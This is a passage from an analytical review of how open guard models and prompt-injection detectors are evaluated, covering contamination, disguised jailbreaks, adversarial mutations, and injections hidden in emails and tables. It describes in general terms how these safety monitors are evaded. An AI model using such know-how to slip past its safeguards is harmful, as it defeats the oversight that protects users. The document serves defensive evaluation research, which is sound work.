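The following recall figures are invented to show the arithmetic. Guard A was trained on the source of test set X, and guard B was trained on neither test set's source.

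| | Test set X | Test set Y |
|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 92% | 74% |
| Guard B | 78% | 70% |

Guard B scores 8 points higher on X than on Y, which we take as the difference in difficulty. Guard A scores 18 points higher on X. Its extra advantage is

d = (92 − 74) − (78 − 70) = 10 points.

Guard A appears 14 points better than guard B on test set X. Under the model, 10 of those points come from familiarity and the other 4 are a real lead, which matches A's 4-point lead on test set Y.

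Four scores are too few to give much confidence in this estimate. If each has an independent standard error of 2 points, the standard error of d is √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 2 to 18. With dozens of guards and test sets, an evaluator could fit the same equation by regression and get a much narrower interval, though related guards shouldn't count as fully independent.

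The estimate also depends on knowing what each guard trained on. If guard B had trained on the source of Y without disclosing it, its score there would be inflated too. The same subtraction would then give 2d, so the true d would be 5. If both guards had trained on X, the inflation would cancel out and nobody could detect it from these four scores. Leaving out pairs with unknown training data is safer than entering them as zeros.

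Even with good records, d includes more than inflation. A developer who cares about self-harm will probably train on self-harm data and also write a better policy for it, and the equation would count the effects of both as familiarity. The size of d also varies. Fomin's table compares the same kind of classifier on the same dataset twice, so the model and dataset effects roughly cancel out. The gap there averages 14 points but ranges from 1 to 25. An evaluator who subtracted 14 points from every score on familiar data would badly undercorrect some and overcorrect others.

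Fitting the equation to recall and the false positive rate separately is better than fitting it to F1 or accuracy, which also change with the mix of safe and unsafe items. The best-known test of guards on new prompts shows how much this matters.

### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guards on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public sources: two jailbreak collections, ordinary conversations, and the *JailbreakBench* (2024) benchmark. The other 145 were new. Most presented a doubtful request as research, fiction or a company's security work, or appealed to sympathy. Others tried to override the system's instructions, asked borderline safety questions or requested something plainly dangerous.

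Each guard classified each prompt once, and a program converted its output to "refuse" or "allow". Young compared accuracy on the public and new prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B was the most accurate guard on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%, a fall of 57.2 points. WildGuard fell by 45.6 points and Llama Guard 3 8B by 26.2. All nine guards in the published comparison did worse on the new prompts. The comparison omits the tenth guard, a community version of Llama Guard.

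Young concludes that contamination may make benchmark scores misleading, and that guards should be judged mainly by how well they generalise. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B generalised best, losing only 6.5 points.

A small gap between scores on public and new prompts is a poor reason to choose a guard, because random guessing would produce no gap. Granite Guardian 3.2 had an accuracy of 56.2% on the public prompts and 49.7% on the new ones. Some of its errors may not have been judgments. According to Young, it flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, and the program probably couldn't read the remaining 38% or so as a verdict. Young also found that Granite Guardian answered the user instead of classifying the message in 11.1% of its responses. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did the same in 13.6%.

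### Counting only the harmful prompts

The public and new prompts also had very different mixes of harmful and safe items. The study's totals are 935 harmful and 510 safe prompts. The rows of its table of sources list 610 safe prompts, which would bring the total to 1,545, but a later table also gives 510, and the published accuracies fit that figure. Qwen3Guard's accuracy of 82.0% on harmful prompts and 91.2% on safe ones works out to about 767 and 465 correct verdicts. Together these are 85.3% of 1,445, which matches the reported overall accuracy.

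Only 10 of the new prompts were safe. The two parts therefore looked like this:

- Public: 800 harmful and 500 safe prompts.
- New: 135 harmful and 10 safe prompts.

A guard that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 500 / 1,300 = 38.5% on the public prompts and 10 / 145 = 6.9% on the new ones. It would appear to lose 31.6 points on new attacks, although it can't detect any attack.

Young doesn't report accuracy on harmful prompts separately for each part, but we can calculate a range from the totals. Qwen3Guard was right on 49 of the 145 new prompts (33.8%). We don't know how many of the ten safe prompts were among them, so we calculate the range by assuming none and then all ten.

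| Qwen3Guard 8B | All ten safe prompts right | All ten safe prompts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts caught | 49 − 10 = 39 of 135 (29%) | 49 of 135 (36%) |
| Public harmful prompts caught | 767 − 39 = 728 of 800 (91%) | 767 − 49 = 718 of 800 (90%) |

Qwen3Guard's fall is therefore real, at 53 to 62 points. The same calculation nearly eliminates Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point gap. Llama Guard 3 caught 21.8% of all 935 harmful prompts, or about 204, and was right on 24.8% of the new prompts, or 36. So it caught between 26 and 36 of the 135 new harmful prompts (19–27%) and between 168 and 178 of the 800 public ones (21–22%). It missed most harmful prompts in both parts, and its higher public score came from the 500 safe prompts it correctly left unflagged.

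The next table repeats the calculation for all nine guards. The figures are approximate because they start from rounded percentages.

| Guard | Published accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% → 41.5% | 84–85% → 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% → 46.9% | 82–83% → 43–50% |
| Nemotron 8B | 64.8% → 24.1% | 48–49% → 19–26% |
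| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% → 27.6% | 48–49% → 22–30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% → 29.7% | 32–34% → 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% → 51.0% | 58–59% → 47–55% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% → 46–53% |

Five guards still do much worse on the new harmful prompts, but for the other four the drop is small or uncertain. These results don't support the claim that every guard degrades substantially, though the three guards that did best on public attacks all lost more than 30 points.

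### New prompts or harder prompts

The new prompts were also better disguised. The public benchmark mostly states harmful requests openly, while many of the new prompts hide the request behind a plausible professional purpose. Those three guards could therefore have found the new prompts difficult even if their training data contained no public test items.

Results on the public sources show how much difficulty can affect error rates. Across all the guards, the error rate ranged from 9% to 28% on the *JailbreakBench* categories and was 57% on one collection of real jailbreaks. Both sources had been public for some time, so a gap of about 30 to 50 points can arise without any new prompts.

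The reference labels are another problem. Young reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for the new prompts, so the annotators agreed far more often than chance would explain. But they were deciding what a system should refuse. Some prompts ask a shop to bend its refund policy, and most guards have no harm category for that. Others are borderline safety questions that many products would want their chatbot to answer. Some of the missed attacks may therefore be disagreements about what to refuse.

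Young concedes that the study can't prove contamination, and that different kinds of prompts or real differences in ability could also explain the gap. The study didn't include a search of any guard's training data, though such a search is possible for WildGuard, whose training set is available.

Young's comparison mostly sets public, plain prompts against new, disguised ones, so either novelty or disguise could explain the lower scores. To separate the two, an evaluator would need four groups of prompts: public and plain, public and disguised, new and plain, and new and disguised. The disguised public prompts could be old benchmark items rewritten with a professional excuse. If Qwen3Guard caught 90% of the new plain prompts but only 35% of each disguised group, disguise would be the problem. If it also did badly on the new plain prompts, familiarity would be the better explanation.

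Angulo and colleagues recommend something similar for detecting learned patterns. Before scoring a model, the evaluator chooses changes that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as different names or numbers, then reports scores on both the original and altered items. For guards, the evaluator also has to check that the reference label still holds, because a new excuse can make a harmful request reasonable.

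### From a perfect score to zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested an open detector from the security company Protect AI. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts they had generated with a language model, but 0.000 on the 200 prompts of *JailbreakBench*. They treat this as evidence that the detector had memorised its training data and completely failed to generalise.

The 50 prompts may well have been familiar to the detector. Neves and colleagues say the prompts overlap with public data, and the model that wrote them could have reproduced well-known attacks. But Neves and colleagues don't report finding any of the prompts in the detector's training data. Fifty prompts are also too few to establish much, since a detector with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 50 right about 8% of the time.

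More importantly, the second test may not have measured the same task. According to Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*, the detector finds prompt injections but "does not detect jailbreak attacks". *JailbreakBench* describes 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. One harmful request asks for a business plan for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks about businesses that have misused donations. Neither contains a prompt injection, so an injection detector should flag neither. If it flags none of the 200 prompts, it has no true positives and an F1 of zero.

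Fomin's results for the same detector support this reading. It caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but none of the plain harmful requests, and it wrongly flagged 4.2% of harmless text. A detector that had only memorised old examples would probably not show that pattern, although Protect AI did train it on at least one public set of jailbreaks.

The F1 of zero is also strange because Neves and colleagues describe it as the highest the detector reached at any threshold. A low enough threshold would have flagged all 200 prompts, and flagging everything on a half-harmful set gives an F1 of 0.67. Either they didn't try low thresholds for this detector, or they didn't vary its threshold at all. Their own guard, GuardNet, had an F1 of 0.714 on this test, only slightly better than flagging everything.

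There is better evidence on how well Protect AI's detector generalises. Its developer reports an accuracy of 99.93% on the usual evaluation data and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets that it hadn't used for training, a modest drop of under 5 points. Recall barely changed, but precision fell from 99.92% to 91.59%, so most of the additional errors were false alarms.

More seriously, Fomin found that the detector caught only 8.0% of injections hidden in material such as emails or code. Catching these is much closer to its intended job than flagging the requests in *JailbreakBench*. But Fomin's test method may explain part of the failure. Protect AI's sample code cuts off every text after 512 tokens, and in the largest of Fomin's three injection datasets, the attack comes at the end of the text. If Fomin kept that limit, the detector never received some of the attacks it missed.

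## How guard models do on unfamiliar subjects, languages and agent tasks

A guard can do badly on an unfamiliar test for several reasons. It may be overfitted, meaning that it learned features of its training data that don't carry over to new items of the kind it was built for. The test may be out of scope, because it requires something the guard wasn't built to do, such as applying a rule it was never given. The guard's threshold may be badly set. The guard may also not receive the whole input. If Protect AI's detector never received the end of a long email, its failure to catch an attack there isn't evidence that it had memorised its training data.

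| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Overfitting | The guard does well on familiar items but badly on new ones of the same kind and difficulty |
| Out of scope | The guard does badly even on simple items of this kind, or improves once it gets the missing rule or information |
| Poor threshold | The guard gives unsafe items higher scores than safe ones, but the cut-off is in the wrong place |

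More than one of these can be true, and we can't tell which from a single low score, such as the 33.8% accuracy that Young found for Qwen3Guard on new prompts.

### Altered prompts with a safe control

Some of the best evidence of overfitting comes from *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Bassani and Sanchez tested 15 models, 13 of them purpose-built guards, on 100 plainly unsafe English prompts from a public test suite. They then altered the prompts, with changes ranging from typos to deliberate attacks, and most of the guards missed far more of them. Adding a single token chosen to mislead the guard got unsafe prompts through 44.5% of the time on average.

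They also made the same changes to 100 safe prompts. IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed at most 5% of the misspelt unsafe prompts, but they also flagged between 7% and 62% of the misspelt safe prompts, compared with 1% to 3% of the originals. The Granite models had apparently learned to treat misspelt English as a sign of danger. No other model flagged more than 3% of the misspelt safe prompts.

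The Granite models missed under 1% of unsafe requests presented using one published attack, but they also flagged about 92% of safe requests presented in the same way, so they were probably recognising the attack's wording. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the attack but kept its logic, the Granite models' average miss rate rose to about 58%. The other eleven models' miss rate also rose, from 53% to 91%, so part of the Granite models' increase is because the new wording was harder to detect. Searching the Granite models' training data for the original attack would show whether memorisation explains the rest.

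ShieldGemma's low recall looks more like a threshold problem. Its two versions missed 26% and 28% of the unaltered unsafe prompts, and in IBM's earlier test ShieldGemma ranked prompts fairly well but flagged too few. The scores would show whether a lower threshold could catch these prompts without many false alarms.

### Finance, medicine and law

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether guards recognise harm expressed in professional jargon. In finance, for example, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, and someone who asks how to hide one may want to mislead investors. Language models generated the 2,275 test items from technical terms on Wikipedia, and three other language models voted on the labels. People with banking experience checked the financial items, but no experts checked the medical or legal ones.

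F1 on the prompts was 84.4% for WildGuard, 71.1% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.3% for ShieldGemma. The researchers' own guard, ExpGuard, reached 93.3%. When they retrained it without the finance, medicine and law data, its F1 fell to 85.3%, about level with WildGuard. This suggests that the other guards lacked relevant training data. But the same process generated the training and test prompts, so ExpGuard may also have learned their style. Testing the guards on prompts written by doctors and lawyers would separate the two effects.

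Specialist training data doesn't fully explain ExpGuard's lead, though. ExpGuard beat WildGuard by 15.3 points on responses, and removing the specialist data lowered ExpGuard's response score by only 0.7 points. Some of the disagreement may also come from differences in policy. The dataset labels a question about how to make a risk-free profit from arbitrage betting as harmful, even though it describes such betting as not always illegal. A guard whose policy has no rule against such betting would be right to allow the question.

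### Six guards on biology

*Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, published by LatchBio in August 2026, is the broadest test of open guards on biological threats. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran six guards on 33 concealed threats and 40 routine research tasks, all written by experts for an earlier benchmark. Each guard classified each item three times, and LatchBio used the majority verdict.

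| Guard | Threats caught (of 33) | Routine tasks flagged (of 40) | Right verdicts (of 73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 25 | 22 | 43 |
| WildGuard | about 11 | 11 | about 40 |
| Nemotron | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 8 | 11 | 37 |
| Shieldstral, best threshold | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold tried | 8 | more than 20 | 27 or fewer |

(The sixth guard, Qwen3Guard, flagged 14 routine tasks, but LatchBio doesn't report how many threats it caught.)

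LatchBio reports an overall accuracy of 58% for Llama Guard 4 and roughly 28% for Nemotron, but its own breakdown works out to 52% for Nemotron. Only Llama Guard 4 did better than a guard that flagged nothing, which would be right on 40 of the 73 items, or 55%. Llama Guard 4 flagged threats 21 percentage points more often than routine tasks, but with so few items the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 42 points.

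The categories Llama Guard 4 assigned with its verdicts were also unreliable. One category in its taxonomy includes biological weapons, and the model assigned it to legitimate research 34 times and to threats 3 times. It flagged most of the threats it caught as "code interpreter abuse", so it may have been reacting to the scripts and data files in the items. An evaluator could test this by attaching similar files to plainly harmless requests.

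LatchBio was able to test the threshold explanation directly for Shieldstral. The threats had a mean score of 0.005 and the routine tasks 0.072, both far below Mistral's usual threshold of 0.5. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a random threat outscored a random routine task only 41% of the time (an AUC of 0.41). LatchBio calls the ordering backwards, but with 73 items the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.54, so Shieldstral's scores may be no better than chance at separating the threats from the routine tasks.

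The policy wording could still be the problem. LatchBio put its biosecurity policy in Shieldstral's instruction field and asked only whether the content should be refused on biosecurity grounds. Mistral's model card, *Shieldstral 1.0*, recommends one policy per question, so narrower questions might work better. An evaluator would need to write them using items outside the test set to avoid fitting the policy to the test.

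LatchBio could also read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, which had a median length of 343 words when the guard correctly flagged a threat and 141 when it missed one. On routine tasks, the reasoning was longer for wrong verdicts (321 words) than for right ones (202). LatchBio explains the two results separately, but a simpler explanation may be that the guard wrote more in both cases when it flagged the item.

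### Whether the biology test was in scope

LatchBio concedes that the items were unlike some guards' training data and that only Llama Guard 4's taxonomy explicitly mentions biological weapons. It argues that guards should cover these weapons anyway, because many AI labs treat them as a central threat. That is a reasonable demand of developers, but it doesn't explain why the guards failed.

The original benchmark's design is a strong reason to consider the items out of scope. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) is designed for AI agents that can open files and run analysis tools, and it hides the hazards in the attached data so that the request itself looks innocent. LatchBio pasted those data into the guards' input, but the guards had no tools for analysing them. WildGuard sometimes responded to long stretches of genetic sequence by repeating itself or inventing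 more sequence instead of giving a verdict.

The routine tasks aren't a perfect set of safe items either. Wintermute and colleagues say that an ideal agent might refuse some of them, and that developers may reasonably set different limits. Some of Llama Guard 4's 22 false alarms may therefore reflect a stricter policy, although its stated reasons make that hard to believe.

Commercial systems had similar trouble on the full benchmark. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on threats and from 7% to 74% on routine tasks. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than threats. Systems with tools and different training failed in the same way, so the open guards' results can be explained without overfitting.

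The scope objection is weaker for Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard, because their developers say they can apply policies that users write. Mistral warns that Shieldstral's reliability varies across subjects and on very long documents, but a rule against helping with biological weapons is still the kind of policy Mistral says it can apply. Mistral doesn't claim that Shieldstral can work out what an unlabelled sequence does, which is a different skill.

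To test whether a guard misses threats because it can't interpret the attached data, an evaluator could add an expert's one-line description of that data to every item, including routine tasks. If the guard then caught the threats, it could apply the policy but not interpret the data. If it still missed them, the problem would be the subject or the policy. Training on the subject can help, at least on similar items. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.992 for a small biomedical classifier, but the training and test prompts came from one protein database, so the result doesn't show how the classifier would do on disguised requests from elsewhere.

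### Instructions hidden in emails and tables

Guards have different work to do when they protect agents that read emails and call other software. In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai used its any-guardrail software to run ten open prompt-injection detectors on attacks from BIPIA, a public benchmark. The attacks were hidden in ordinary emails (11,250) and tables (22,550). Mozilla.ai also ran the detectors on 11,248 harmless prompts from WildGuard's data.

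Mozilla.ai reports precision and recall but not false positive rates, which we can calculate from the item counts. PIGuard, for example, caught about 10,800 email attacks with a precision of 0.79. That implies about 2,870 false alarms on the 11,248 harmless prompts, since 10,800 × (1 / 0.79 − 1) ≈ 2,870.

| Detector | Email attacks caught | Table attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
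| Deepset | 100% | 100% | about 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | about 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | about 6% |
| Pangolin | 67% | 77% | about 32% |
| Protect AI v2 | 58% | 4% | about 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | about 1% |

PIGuard flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts, which would make most products unusable, although Mozilla.ai concludes that it is a strong detector that still lets harmless prompts through. PIGuard caught a smaller share of the attacks in tables than in emails, but its F1 was higher on tables (0.91 versus 0.86) because the table test has twice as many attacks for the same number of harmless prompts.

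The test also lacks harmless emails and tables. A detector that flagged every email would have perfect recall on emails, and the harmless chat prompts wouldn't reveal that it flags harmless emails too. The obvious control is the same emails and tables with the hidden instructions removed.

Sentinel's drop in recall from 82% to 2% is more informative, because Sentinel had to find the same general kind of attack in a different format. It may have overfitted to prose, or it may have truncated long tables before reaching the attack. Splitting each table into short, overlapping pieces would test the second explanation. If recall stayed low, the raw scores would show whether a lower threshold could help.

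Added text can change a guard's verdict even when the text contains no hidden instructions. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) compares guards' verdicts on the same request with and without retrieved documents, the reference material that many chatbots look up before answering. On average, the documents changed 10.9% of verdicts for input guards and 8.4% for output guards. Most of these changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one.

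Researchers also have to adapt chat guards to long records of an agent's actions. *AgentDoG* (2026) gives such guards one exchange at a time and labels the whole record unsafe if the guard flags any exchange. With a false positive rate F on each of n exchanges, and independent errors, the rate for the whole record is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ.

A guard that wrongly flags 5% of safe exchanges would wrongly flag 40% of safe records with ten exchanges. A low score could therefore come from the rule for converting verdicts on exchanges into a verdict on the record, rather than from the guard's judgment of any exchange. Developers have since built guards for whole records, including AgentDoG's own guard and *StepGuard*. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assesses guards on sequences of tool calls.

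### Faulty function calls

In its second experiment, Mozilla.ai tested whether two open judge models, FlowJudge and GLIDER, could tell if an agent had called the right function with enough information. The 13,054 items and their labels came from HammerBench, a test of function calling. FlowJudge had an F1 of 0.09 and GLIDER 0.38. Mozilla.ai doesn't say whether it calculated these scores for the faulty calls or the correct ones, so we can't tell how they compare with guessing.

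FlowJudge did better when its prompt included three worked examples. In each of three runs, its F1 was 0.50, its recall 0.52 and its precision 0.61 to 0.63. For a single class, F1 can't be lower than both precision and recall, so these figures are probably averages over several classes, and we can't safely compare them with the first result.

The three runs had the same F1, but their verdicts on individual items often differed. Cohen's kappa between runs was only 0.26 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. FlowJudge gave one correct call scores of 1, 2 and 1 out of 2. It marked the call down once for missing information, even though the same explanation had just listed that information as present and every criterion as met.

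The most likely explanation is that neither judge was built for this task, as Mozilla.ai points out. Giving the same prompt to Phi-3.5-mini, the general model that both judges are built on, would be a useful control. If it also failed, the task would probably be too hard for models of this kind. If it did much better, the judges' training would have made them too specialised. Ordinary code can check whether a function is in the list of available tools, so an evaluator could ask the judge only about relevance.

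### Ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison between guards and general models in several languages. The researchers started with questions written by experts from six African countries on subjects such as health and law. GPT-5 wrote a policy for each question. Other language models then wrote one conversation that followed the policy and one that broke it, and each conversation was labelled accordingly. The researchers translated the material with Google Translate and filtered out poor translations, leaving 2,307 test items in ten languages.

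The table gives F1 scores for three guards and the general models they were fine-tuned from.

| Model | All in English | Local conversation, English policy | All in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss 20b | 98.5 | 81.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
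| gpt-oss 120b | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |

Llama Guard 3's low score is mostly a scope problem. It scored only 50.2 in English, because it judged the conversations by its own harm categories while the labels followed the new policies. Moving to African languages cost it another 6 to 13 points. Someone who saw only its final score of 37.6 might blame the language for all of it. (Llama 3.1's 96.2 may be slightly flattering, since a larger Llama 3.1 model helped write the conversations.)

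For the guards that accept policies, language is the main difficulty. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 12.6 points lower than the model it was fine-tuned from when the policy was translated, though it was slightly ahead in the other two settings. OpenAI's fine-tuning may have overfitted it to English policies, but the smaller version doesn't show this effect. An evaluator should check whether the larger guard gave more unreadable answers before concluding that it was overfitted.

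Current AI can handle these languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeats an older test of harmful requests in ten languages, including Swahili and Bengali, on 13 recent chatbots. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the share of unsafe answers in less widely used languages was within one percentage point of the share in languages such as English. An open guard may therefore lag behind the model it protects in the languages where a company is least able to check the guard's decisions. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) proposes a statistical model that separates a system's general ability from the difficulty of a language or prompt, and from failures on particular prompts in particular languages.

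### The same policy in English and Farsi

Mozilla.ai's humanitarian case study, *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, changes only the language of the policy. Three chatbots answered 30 questions that asylum seekers or officials might ask, each in English and Farsi. Three judges, FlowJudge, GLIDER and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano (which isn't an open model), scored the answers under an English policy and a Farsi translation of it. A co-author fluent in Farsi also scored the answers for comparison.

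When only the policy's language changed, GLIDER's score changed by at least two points on its five-point scale for 78 of 180 answers (43%). GPT-5-nano, which could only pass or fail an answer, changed its verdict in about 15% of cases. FlowJudge's score changed by two points in three cases.

FlowJudge's consistency is less impressive because it gave nearly everything high marks. On average, the human gave Mistral Small's Farsi answers 3.55 out of 5 and its English answers 4.10. FlowJudge, with the English policy, scored the Farsi answers higher, at 4.65 against 4.20 for the English ones.

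Adjusting the threshold can correct a judge that is always too strict or too lenient by the same amount. GLIDER's average scores were 0.49 to 1.79 points below the human's, depending on the chatbot and language, so no single adjustment would work. Some of the changes in its scores between policies may also be random, since GLIDER and FlowJudge each ran only once. Running GLIDER twice with the same English policy would show how much its scores vary by chance, and only variation beyond that could be due to language.

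The case study's policies came from an earlier evaluation of 120 scenario pairs in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto. Native speakers scored chatbots' answers, and the team turned the recurring failures into rules. Some of the criteria required accurate information about matters such as appeal deadlines. The judges read only text and couldn't look anything up, but they often declared the facts correct anyway. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), the follow-up that Mozilla presented at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, tests whether search tools help. In Montreal, 35 participants picked scenarios and compared judges with and without tools.

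Judges with and without tools gave the same verdict 90% of the time. This is weak evidence that tools matter little, because GPT-5-nano made only 0.2 tool calls per run on average, so most of its comparisons were between two judges that hadn't looked anything up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web on every run. In one case, a judge with tools found a factual error that the judge without them had missed, and lowered the verdict from a pass to borderline. To learn whether tools make judges more accurate, the team would have to count only the runs in which the judge used them and have someone check the facts independently.

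## What agreement between guard models can show

Agreement between guards can be weak evidence that their verdicts are right, as it was for Mozilla's judges. An evaluator who has no human labels can run several guards on the same messages and count how often their verdicts match. But two guards also agree when both are wrong, so the count is only useful to someone who knows how their mistakes are related.

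### Agreement beyond chance

When nearly every item is safe, two guards will agree on most items even if neither can recognise harm. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose one guard flags a share p of the items and the other flags a share q. If they chose those items at random, they would agree on a share

p_e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With an observed agreement of p_a, kappa is

κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

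*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses the same formula to compare a judge's verdicts before and after a policy is reworded. It notes that kappa also falls when a judge's verdicts vary from run to run.

*MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much correcting for chance agreement can matter. It describes a platform for attacking chatbots and grading their answers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the judge. To check the judge, the team ran WildGuard on 1,175 answers to direct harmful requests. The two models agreed on 98.3% of them, but kappa was only 0.65.

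An agreement of 98.3% means 20 disagreements. WildGuard alone flagged 2 of those, so the judge alone flagged 18. The per-chatbot results add up to 37 answers that the judge graded as full compliance, so both flagged the other 19.

| | Judge flags the answer | Judge passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **WildGuard flags the answer** | 19 | 2 |
| **WildGuard passes the answer** | 18 | 1,136 |

WildGuard flagged 21 answers (1.8%) and the judge 37 (3.1%), so the chance agreement is

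p_e = 0.018 × 0.031 + 0.982 × 0.969 ≈ 95.2%,

and kappa is (98.3 − 95.2) / (100 − 95.2) ≈ 0.65. A guard that never flagged anything would have agreed with the judge on 96.9% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.

Wang and colleagues conclude that WildGuard substantially corroborates the judge. That is fair for the answers the judge passed, but WildGuard flagged only about half of the answers the judge graded as harmful. The judge also graded some answers as partial compliance. If we count those as harmful too, the judge flagged 53 answers, and the reported agreement of 97.3% implies that these included all 21 that WildGuard flagged. WildGuard therefore passed 32 answers that the judge graded as at least partly harmful. Either the judge was too strict or WildGuard missed many harmful answers, and the comparison can't show which.

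On 290 answers from longer attacks, WildGuard agreed with the judge's broader standard only 77.9% of the time. Kappa was still 0.53, close to the 0.56 for direct requests, because harmful answers were common in this sample and chance agreement was therefore much lower than for direct requests. When only full compliance counted as harmful, kappa fell to 0.28. Part of that fall came from a difference in strictness. WildGuard flagged 59% of the answers and the judge flagged 35% under this narrower standard, so they had to disagree on at least 24%. Kappa could not have exceeded about 0.54 even if they had ranked the answers identically.

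Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't distinguish agreement on correct labels from agreement on wrong ones. If two guards are each 90% accurate and make independent errors on a test where half the items are unsafe, they agree on 82% of items and have a kappa of 0.64. Two copies of a guard that is only 60% accurate have a kappa of 1 because they label every item the same way.

### Accuracy from three guards

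An evaluator with three guards can work out each one's accuracy without labels, but only under strong assumptions. The idea goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated several observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate how often each observer errs. It then gives the more reliable observers more weight, updates the answers, and repeats until the estimates settle.

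*Fast and Three-rious* (2020) uses a more direct formula, which needs only the pairwise agreement. Suppose half the items are unsafe, each guard is equally accurate on safe and unsafe items, and one guard's errors tell us nothing about another's. We code an "unsafe" verdict as +1 and a "safe" verdict as −1, and write v_i for guard i's verdict and y for the right answer. The product v_i × y is +1 when the guard is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

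a_i = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The evaluator doesn't know y, but can multiply two guards' verdicts. Since y × y is always 1, v_i × v_j equals (v_i × y) × (v_j × y). If the errors are independent, the average of this product is

c_ij = a_i × a_j.

Three guards give three such equations, and dividing them removes two of the unknowns:

c_12 × c_13 / c_23 = a_1², so a_1 = √(c_12 × c_13 / c_23), and accuracy = (1 + a_1) / 2.

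If the three guards' true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 80%, then a is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The best guard would agree with each of the others on 74% of items, and those two would agree with each other on 68%, so the evaluator would observe c_12 = c_13 = 0.48 and c_23 = 0.36. The formula gives a_1 = √(0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36) = 0.8, which corresponds to the correct accuracy of 90%.

If the two weaker guards are copies of the same model, they agree on everything, so c_23 is 1. The best guard's estimated accuracy then falls to 74% (a_1 = 0.48), and the copies' rises to 100%.

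| Errors of the two weaker guards | c_23 | Estimate for the best guard (truly 90%) | Estimate for the weaker guards (truly 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.36 | 90% | 80% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 0.55 | 82% | 87% |
| Identical | 1.00 | 74% | 100% |

Few evaluators would knowingly include the same guard twice, so the middle row is more worrying. There, a correlation of 0.3 between the weaker guards' errors is enough for the estimates to rank them above the best guard. The estimates are equal at a correlation of about 0.19.

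A fourth guard can reveal the problem. If its errors are independent of the other guards' errors, the estimate for the best guard is 90% when the evaluator combines that guard with the fourth guard and one of the copies, but 74% with both copies. Conflicting estimates show that an assumption is wrong, but consistent estimates don't rule that out, because all four guards could share the same mistakes to a similar degree.

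The formula can also fail when a guard's accuracy differs between safe and unsafe items. For example, three guards that never flag anything are right on every safe item and wrong on every unsafe one. They agree perfectly, so the formula rates all three as perfect, even though each is wrong on half the items in a half-unsafe sample. To correct for the difference in accuracy, the evaluator can subtract the product of the two guards' average verdicts from each c_ij. On a half-unsafe sample, the formula then gives each guard's balanced accuracy.

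On real traffic, the corrected a shrinks to 2√(π(1 − π)) times its true value, where π is the unsafe share. At 1% unsafe, three guards like our example guard would each get an estimated balanced accuracy of about 57%, although the true figure is 87.5%. An evaluator who knew π could undo the shrinkage, but evaluators without labels usually don't know it. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) has a three-classifier method for known class shares, but it also requires independent errors.

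Weak guards also make the estimates noisy. The error bound in *Fast and Three-rious* grows with the fifth power of 1/a for the weakest classifier, so the bound is 243 times larger if the weakest guard is 60% accurate (a = 0.2) than if it is 80% accurate (a = 0.6). This is a worst-case bound, but it's a good reason to leave out guards that barely beat guessing.

### Why guards make the same mistakes

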